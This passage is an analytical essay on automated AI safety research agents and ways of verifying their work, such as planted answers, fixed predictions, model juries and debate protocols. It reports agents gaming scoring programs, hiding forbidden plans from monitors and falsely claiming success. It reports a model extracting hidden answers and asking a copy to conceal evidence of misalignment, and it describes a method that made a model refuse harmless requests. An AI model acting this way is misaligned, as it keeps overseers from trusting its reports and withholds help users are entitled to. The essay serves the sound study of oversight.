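Agents do best when a program can score their work. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents worked on a small version of the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. A weak model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. In the main experiment, the labels recorded which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

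PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on true labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from true labels. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000. Unlike the researchers, the agents could invent new methods, and they worked for a total of 800 hours. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can make rapid progress on this problem than that they are better researchers.

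The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, and some worked out the right answer to a test question by changing only their predicted label for it and checking whether the score went up. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

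Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The 0.97 may be too high because the agents could keep checking the test score.

The best method also worked on maths and programming data, while another worked only on maths. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not adapted it well enough. Even so, a high PGR on two small models was a poor predictor of the result on a large one.

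### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the target harder to game. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten known failures in open models with about two to seven billion weights. The failures included deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, the agents worked against three to five benchmarks. Their score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

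share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on the three benchmarks with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so an agent can't earn a good score by neglecting one benchmark. If an agent closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 0.33, but the geometric mean is 0.

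For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing reduced the bad behaviour in most simulated conversations and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

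However, the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and saw the score each time. The best of 150 noisy scores will also tend to be too high. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the answer it would have given without any pressure to lie. Much of the agents' advantage there may have come from being able to test and revise their methods.

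The study's results also depended heavily on the choice of proxy. When agents worked against only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two similar benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the result on the other worse. In a separate run that tackled ten failures together on a larger model, the highest-scoring method got more than twice the score of the best acceptable one, partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and automatically rejected the method.

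Past a certain point, a better score in the agents' ranking may not mean a safer model. An automated auditor rated deception in conversations from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods this closely for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

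They also checked that the models kept their general abilities, but at these sample sizes the check would reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, sounds more general than the paper's own title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

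These results support the first premise. Agents can improve a proxy quickly, and then people have to decide what the improvement means. Interpretability researchers would have to make the same decision with less established proxies. For example, the head-swapping score does not depend on what an agent writes about the heads, so an agent could raise it without explaining them any better.

### When a score depends on what counts as cheating

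In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol even on software tasks with fairly clear criteria. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

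The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring honest work but can underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have done properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for avoiding the task. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the suite has few long tasks. METR (2026) estimated that 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and The Decoder reports that only five were designed to take 16 hours or more.

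METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement may be right, but it is much less precise than the original measurement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of this review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

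### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The premise about human approval can hold even if training makes agents more accurate. Suppose agents write 100 reports, 20 of which contain a serious mistake, and reviewers notice 15 of these mistakes and miss five. If training teaches the agents to avoid the 15 noticeable mistakes, all the remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers miss, but the number of wrong reports that get past reviewers will still be five.

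The situation gets worse if the agents learn to disguise those 15 mistakes instead of avoiding them, because up to 20 wrong reports could then pass. It also gets worse if reviewers become careless because they have too many reports to read. Bowkis and colleagues expect pressure toward both, but the harm from training depends largely on whether it removes mistakes or hides them.

Many of the mistakes are easy to see at present. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that some of the researchers had co-written and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting whether the data given to a model has changed since its training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend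 on the model, and further credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

The agents handled the engineering without help, except for one software bug. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that crashed. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable, then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.

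One of the mistakes would be especially serious in interpretability. The agent studying changes in data tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". An agent that failed to find signs of deception with a few tools could make the same leap and report that the model was honest.

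Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments to get a better review. The agents started with more attractive claims and gave them up when the data did not support them. They also asked for automated reviews, which raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed.

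This is some evidence against the idea that agents already produce compelling research with hidden flaws. But it comes from only two questions, and the reviewers had co-written the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults, so the result was not limited to one model.

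The reviewers were also unusually well prepared because they had spent months on the same question. Less expert reviewers might have accepted some of the conclusions they rejected. Even an expert's review doesn't show how many mistakes the expert missed. To measure that, researchers need questions that look open to the reviewer but have answers known to someone else. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after the agent's training data ended, or questions that specialists can judge reliably and other people can't.

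There is better evidence that agents falsely claim success when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which the models' developers gave them impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a researcher who asks an agent to explain an unfamiliar circuit doesn't know whether a short, correct explanation exists.

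### Mistakes that people would not make

An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. A reviewer who reads the test questions carefully might never think to check the file name.

Wen and colleagues are experienced researchers who worked hard to make their tests difficult to exploit, but they didn't foresee how the agents would exploit them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Both agents left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

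But people understood these mistakes once they found them, and drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests is also a common human error. Wen and colleagues report that their agents' ideas are understandable for now, and that checking them took far less time than thinking of them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because an agent could then find a method that works for reasons nobody can understand.

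The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the premise. Agents make mistakes that experts don't anticipate, but so far experts have recognised those mistakes when they looked at what the agents did. This is less reassuring if agents produce more research than anyone has time to examine.

### Whether anyone would find the mistake in time

Bowkis and colleagues compare alignment research with nineteenth-century physics. Most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea. Physicists were wrong for decades, but they could safely keep testing the idea until they corrected the mistake.

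Researchers can often correct their agents in the same way. When the method that Wen and colleagues tried at production scale gave almost no benefit, they lost some time and learned that it did not transfer. But if a safety assessment is overconfident, the company may find the mistake only when the model does harm. If the model then helps assess its successor, the first mistake can also lead to others.

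But companies do get some warning. METR reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its models inside the company revealed several incidents, including attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions. A company that first uses a model internally, under close supervision, can correct its assessment of the model if such incidents contradict it. Supervision would not help with a model that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity the company never gives it during the trial. The fourth premise is strongest for failures like that, and none of these experiments tests it.

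METR is reassured that the misbehaviour in these incidents was so easy to see, partly because OpenAI does not train its models on what they write in their private reasoning. Such training could teach models to conceal their intentions. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because an outside evaluator without deep access to the company's systems could not tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

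### When the investigator means to mislead

Some agents already try to deceive the programs that oversee them to get a better score. Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 proposed methods and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a lucky score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One agent reasoned that it could defend the plan "as a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported, but the count includes only cheating that the monitors recognised.

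Researchers have also shown that language models can write misleading explanations of network features that an overseeing model accepts.

Intent matters because it changes where the errors are. Suppose an agent reports 200 results, and people rerun 20 chosen at random. If honest mistakes affect 20 of the 200, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one, which would prompt them to look more closely. If a dishonest agent falsifies only the one result that the conclusion depends on, their chance of finding it is 10%. That chance falls to zero if the agent knows in advance which results people will check.

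People could rerun the most important result instead of one chosen at random. But in a large body of evidence, they may not know which result that is. If they ask the agent, they are relying on the judgement they set out to check.

The agents that Chen and colleagues caught were trying to win at a benchmark, and nothing suggests that they wanted to protect a dangerous model. But an investigator can do harm without that aim. If it earns a reward for every convincing explanation, it has a reason to make a weak explanation look strong, whatever model it is studying.

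### When investigator and subject are related

In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, each agent helps assess its successor, so the investigator and the subject will usually have the same developer and similar training. Chen and colleagues have tried a small version of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early form of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on one general index. In about 60 hours, with only about 2,400 training examples, the early model reached 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

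Claude models did much of the checking in that study too. In the main experiments, the agents and the monitor that approved their code ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the simulated conversations.

An investigator model that is closely related to its subject may be better at predicting how the subject is likely to respond to a question. But it may also share the subject's blind spots, and if one of its tests showed signs of being a test, the subject might be well placed to detect them. Bowkis and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models can identify who wrote a text from subtle clues. A human reviewer might see nothing unusual in a test that the subject recognised as written by a related model.

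A shared hidden aim would be worse. If the investigator is an exact copy of the subject, any hidden aim that training gave to one is also in the other. If a copy with that aim would always conceal the subject's aim, the report will be clean whether or not the aim exists. A clean report is then no evidence that the subject lacks the aim, just as good behaviour is no evidence when a model recognises an audit and behaves well throughout.

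Auditing games don't usually measure the risk that an investigator will cover up for a subject whose aims it shares. In AuditBench, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated versions of Llama with planted behaviours that it had no reason to share. A shared aim also wouldn't always lead to a cover-up. Two copies of a model that each aim for a high score may have no reason to protect each other, and the investigator might gain by exposing the subject.

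Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own text above other text that people considered equally good, and that this tendency was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. An investigator with this bias might be too generous to an explanation written by a copy of itself. It doesn't follow that the investigator would hide a copy's dangerous aim, which is a much more deliberate act than giving a generous mark.

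METR mentions a closer case. The incidents that OpenAI reported to it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR doesn't say in its post how many attempts there were or whether the other instance complied, so the incidents show that a model may ask a copy for help but not how often the copy would give it.

Other results suggest that AI models do not automatically overlook faults in the work of related models. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude models caught Claude agents cheating. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the automated reviewer in the agents' own system never accepted their papers, even after up to 15 rounds of revision. It was more lenient than the human experts, but an outside reviewing tool was more lenient still, so being part of the same system does not explain the leniency well. The main agents also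 caught all five cases that Kirgis and colleagues found in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result.

In all these cases, the developers had told the model to look for faults, and it had no obvious reason to hide them. A harder test would be to train the same hidden aim into both an investigator and its subject, then compare the investigator's reports with those of an otherwise identical investigator that lacks the aim.

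## Which trust arrangements carry over to interpretability

When an AI agent studies a closely related model, its question may be vague, the model may recognise when it is being tested, and the agent may have its own reason to mislead. Mathematicians and laboratory scientists have mostly faced one of these difficulties at a time. Their trust arrangements should therefore be judged against each difficulty separately, and then against all three together.

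### Seven arrangements compared

In this table, "yes" means that an arrangement still gives people good reason to believe a result despite the difficulty, and "no" means that it gives them little or no reason to.

| Trust arrangement | Where it has worked | Fuzzy specification | Strategic subject | Misleading investigator | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks a certificate | formal proofs, bounds on tiny networks | No | Yes, for the inputs that the statement covers | Yes, if the checker is sound | No |
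| People review only the statement | very long formal proofs | Partly | Partly | Only if a program checks the rest | No |
| Independent investigators repeat the work | chemistry, proofs checked in two systems | Partly | No | Yes, if they really are independent | No |
| Others rerun complete records | Adam's yeast experiments, circuit studies | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Blind tests with planted answers | auditing games | Yes, for the planted cases | Partly | Partly | No |
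| Predictions of new interventions, fixed in advance | Adam's yeast experiments | Mostly | Partly | Mostly, if others choose the interventions | Partly |
| AI systems argue before a judge | short debates on factual questions | Partly | No | Yes in theory | No |

### Certificates, statements and records

Mechanical checking relies on a sound checker and on a statement precise enough for a program to read. It can work even when the subject is strategic, because a proof about a model would still hold if the model recognised tests. Nobody has proved much about a large model yet, because such proofs are hard to find. Fuzzy questions are a more serious obstacle, because no program can check a claim about hidden aims until people have defined what a hidden aim is.

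Mathematicians can save a lot of reading by reviewing only the statement, because the kernel has checked everything else. No kernel has checked an agent's conclusion that "these heads copy names", and careful reading won't show whether it is true. But reading can show that the agent has answered the wrong question. If people asked whether a model deceives its users and the agent reports a score of 98% on an honesty test, a reader can see that the result covers only behaviour in the test. The table therefore gives statement review some credit against fuzzy questions and strategic subjects.

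Complete records let outsiders find mistakes that a report leaves out. For example, Bai and colleagues collect research agents' original plans, which can show whether an agent quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave a better result. But an agent that writes its own log can leave out the experiments that went badly, so separate software should keep the record. Exact reruns are also less useful for testing a strategic model, because if it behaved well in the original test, it will probably do so again.

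### Planted answers that the investigator doesn't recognise

Planting a known answer in a model gives a fuzzy question a definite answer, at least for that model. Researchers have used planted answers mainly to measure investigators' skill, but they could also check investigators' honesty by mixing planted cases with ordinary work. Suppose an agent conceals what it finds in one case out of five and can't tell which cases are planted. With 15 planted cases, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%.

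An agent that recognises the planted cases can report honestly on those and mislead people about the rest, just as a strategic model can behave well only in tests. To catch an agent that covers up only for its own successor, people would have to plant aims in close copies of the successor and hide the list of copies from the agent. Planted answers are the most direct way to find out how often an investigator is right, but because of these problems their entry in the table is only "partly".

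### Predictions fixed in advance

An interpretability agent could predict the results of experiments, as Adam did with yeast. It would submit an explanation of a network, other people would choose changes to the network, and the agent would have to predict the effect of each change before anyone made it.

Barez proposes a version of this for repairing models. In his example, a medical system links a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, but the patient belongs to a group in which the usual link does not hold. An agent would predict the side effects of several possible edits before correcting the model, then check what had changed. A good repair would leave the model able to suggest iron deficiency when that was the right diagnosis. The proposal is a research agenda, and Barez has not yet reported results.

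Researchers can already make it hard to change a plan unnoticed after seeing the data. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of models that exploit the judge scoring them, AI agents wrote a specification for each stage from the author's design. After the author reviewed it, they locked it with a *hash*, a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches, so a person who received the code before the experiment can tell whether the specification has changed, but not whether it was any good.

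Correct predictions count for more if they are hard to guess. If ten interventions could each raise or lower a score with equal probability, a guesser would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts. But most changes to a large network may have no visible effect on a given task. If 90% of the chosen interventions change nothing, an agent that always predicts "no change" will get all ten right about 35% of the time. Evaluators should therefore choose interventions for which rival explanations lead to different predictions.

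The "mostly" verdict for fuzzy questions is contestable, because somebody still has to decide which predictions matter. But predictions avoid many arguments over labels. Two researchers who disagree about whether to call something a previous-token head can still agree on how much the output changed when they switched it off. An agent that described the head wrongly would make bad predictions, whichever label the researchers preferred.

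Strategic models are harder to check. A model can control its answers in a test more easily than it can make a false account of its components predict what happens when outsiders switch them off. But its internals can also mislead if it recognises the inputs as a test. Testers can ask the agent to predict what will happen when they suppress that recognition. A correct prediction would be useful evidence, though weaker if the model could still recognise the test in other ways.

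A misleading agent could also predict every result correctly and lie about what the results mean. For example, it might describe components that detect tests as components that detect formal writing. Both descriptions lead to the same prediction on most test questions, which tend to be formal, but to different predictions on a formal letter from a real user. To tell them apart, someone has to think of trying a case like the letter. Advance predictions are the only arrangement in the table rated even "partly" in the last column, and they depend on people who are good at imagining how an explanation could be wrong.

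### When several reviewers share a blind spot

Repetition relies on different investigators making different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Everyone misses the 10% of errors that fall into it. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining errors independently, which brings their individual total back to 20%. The probability that all three miss an error is now

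0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101.

The group is now more than twelve times as likely to miss an error, although none of its members is any worse. Seven more reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring the chance of a miss below 10%, but one more who misses 20% of errors independently of the others would reduce it to about 2%.

A model that behaves strategically can itself create the blind spot, so ten unrelated teams could test it and all get the same reassuring results. Repetition by different teams may still help if the model recognises one team's tests and not another's, but one team could vary its tests just as well. The benefit comes from using methods that fail in different ways, as when King's team tested purified proteins instead of growing more yeast.

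### How often language models make the same mistakes

A panel of language models from different companies would be a convenient replacement for human reviewers. Since 2025, several studies have measured how independent such a panel would be.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where many of the questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that better models may be less useful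 as checks on one another.

Such correlations also affect models that grade other models, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Models agree on wrong answers partly because some questions have a wrong answer that looks right to almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when comparing 38 models on ten benchmarks. Their score is 0 if two models share wrong answers only as often as expected from their error rates and from how other models answer, and 1 if they share as many as possible. They estimated how differently two models work by measuring how much better a program compressed the models' writing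 together than separately. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the excess of shared mistakes but did not remove it.

Shared mistakes limit how much voting among models can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

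Researchers can allow for correlated errors if they have measured the correlation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 in juries of copies of one Qwen model. Across all the single-model juries, calculations that assumed independence were typically wrong about a jury's accuracy by eight or nine percentage points, and accounting for the correlation reduced that error to less than one point. Mixed juries also did worse than independence would predict.

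People's errors may be less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on other questions. The comparison is therefore rough, but it is a reason to keep at least one person on the panel.

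All these studies used questions whose answers people knew or later learned. None of them shows how often models make the same mistake when they interpret a neural network, where nobody has correct answers to check against and a shared mistake would look like agreement.

### Correct results and an overconfident conclusion

Correlated results can mislead even when each one is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose that each result is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming, and that we start from even odds. If the results are independent, the odds of honesty rise to 1,024 to one (2¹⁰), and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

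But the papers may all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the results therefore tell us nothing, the probability of scheming is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, which is fifty times as high. The agent may have run every experiment properly and stated the uncertainty of each paper correctly. The overall assessment is still far too confident, because it counts one reason ten times.

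A safety assessment may need hundreds of results, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that the uncertainties in these results can be linked in several ways. Agents share weights and training, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Mathematicians seldom have this problem, since one valid proof is enough. A careful reader will notice if two papers use the same interpretability tool, but comparing papers two at a time doesn't reveal every link. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, there are three facts to record: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

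The links can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. If a new model learns to do so, the arguments in all those papers fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, such as diagrams of which uncertainties depend on which others. These would help with known dependencies but would miss any that nobody has thought of.

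### How a debate can catch a false claim

Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed *debate* for questions where people can't check all the evidence themselves. Two AI systems argue, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge who couldn't have answered the original question decides a much smaller point on which the systems disagree.

A dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many smaller claims that its opponent can't find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A debater who falsely claims that the number is prime can divide all the possible factors into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that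 at least one of these claims is false but has no practical way to tell which. An agent defending a dangerous model might similarly divide its case into thousands of claims about individual components.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get around this by restricting the arguments that the first debater, Alice, may use. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. A rule that everyone has accepted in advance turns these answers into an answer to the larger claim.
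2. The second debater, Bob, calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the smaller claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the next round is about that claim.

After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim directly.

Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet this test, but the claim is false, then at most 49 do, and she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob, checking one of the 66 at random, has about a one in four chance of picking one of those. If Alice says that only 50 papers meet the test, a single lie could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The sensitivity, ρ,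 is therefore about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob never has to work out which papers Alice lied about, so she gains nothing by hiding a false claim among the others.

If Alice's original claim is false, she loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. With three rounds and a limit of ρ = 4, that is at least one in 64, so repeating the debate about 290 times would give about a 99% chance of catching her. By comparison, if every claim had 99 parts, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. If Alice is right and has a stable enough argument, she can always win by telling the truth. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol could do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions.

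The earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues handles the same kinds of problem but gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over many questions. The first version of their main theorem was wrong because of how they defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who also worked on the newer protocol, found the error and helped correct it.

### Where fuzzy questions break the guarantee

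The proof assumes that the person at the end of the debate answers correctly. For many claims about a network, experts would disagree even about the smallest parts, such as what to call a single attention head. Bowkis and colleagues think that dividing a question can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often that is true in alignment research an open question.

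The rule for combining the smaller claims is a more serious problem. The guarantee requires a rule that gives the right answer whenever the smaller claims are right, and correlated evidence can make any simple rule fail. If 66 papers depend on one mistaken theory, each may be correct about what it measured, and a majority vote will still give the wrong answer. Bob can check any number of these papers without finding a false claim. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols can't judge an overall safety assessment, which has to combine many correlated probabilities.

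Some true claims also have no argument stable enough to use. Li and colleagues note that if a claim is true only when all of its n parts are true, then ρ = n. The claim "None of these 1,000 components helps to conceal an aim" would have a sensitivity of 1,000, because one exception would make it false. Alice would lose under any practical limit on sensitivity, even if she were right. This failure is cautious, but safety assessors often want to make claims of this form. Alice would need a different argument that could be wrong only if many separate pieces of evidence were wrong.

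Debaters also can't cite evidence that neither of them has. If a strategic model has behaved well in every test, both debaters will be arguing over the same misleading results.

### Whether judges pick the right side

In practice, the judges' own beliefs and biases matter a lot. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, held debates about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Before and after reading a debate, human judges chose which of two statements was true. By design, about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement.

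This is encouraging, but judges guessing at random would have been right half the time. When the researchers combined people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not seen debated. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

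Models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Panels of models brought no significant gain. When similar judges discussed a case, those who began in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those who began in a wrong minority corrected theirs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding, but for fields in which people can verify the answers.

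A capable debater might learn to exploit its judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that one side can shift people's verdicts in its favour by exploiting their biases. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris suggests using juries instead of single judges. He warns that a jury helps only if its members' errors are fairly independent, and that it can amplify a bias they all share.

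### Dividing the work between people and agents

These verdicts suggest that agents could run most of the experiments while people keep three jobs. People would set the question, because a program can't tell whether a definition captures what they meant. They would choose the test interventions and keep these and the planted answers secret, because an agent that knew them could prepare for them. They would also judge what the results imply, because correct results can still lead to an overconfident conclusion.

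*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* divided the work roughly this way. The author proposed the questions and hypotheses, reviewed the results of each stage, and decided whether to continue. The agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and calculated all the statistics. They also drafted the specifications and helped interpret the results, so the roles overlapped somewhat. Bowkis and colleagues expect this division to shift further as agents improve, until people act more like a funding body that reads the reports and allocates the money.

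One objection is that human reviewers would become the bottleneck. Reviewers in the study by Bai and colleagues took an average of 2.2 hours for each piece of research. If agents produced 1,000 pieces a week, reviewing them would take 55 people working full time. A company that required this would lose much of the speed it wanted from automation, and its reviewers would be under pressure to hurry.

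One reply is that the work left to people need not grow with the number of experiments, because a well-chosen question or a set of planted cases can serve thousands of runs, and agents can do the reruns. This is convincing for the first two jobs but less so for the third, because each new result may depend on assumptions it shares with older ones.

Agents could also reduce how much people have to read. If they only chose the most important papers, people would have to trust their choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a method they call *compactification*, in which an agent writes a few new pieces of research that capture the lessons of a large collection of papers. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the accuracy of its predictions would determine the first agent's score. People could then study a short, informative set of results.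 But the score rewards agreement with the original papers, so a mistake they all share would remain in the short version.

Another option is to accept the bottleneck of human review but limit it to high-stakes decisions. A wrong label on one attention head does little harm, and later work can correct it. A decision to deploy a model is much rarer and may be impossible to reverse, so people can spend weeks examining the assumptions behind it while agents continue with other experiments. This would slow a company down only where a mistake could be disastrous, but the company would have to wait for the answer even if a rival did not.
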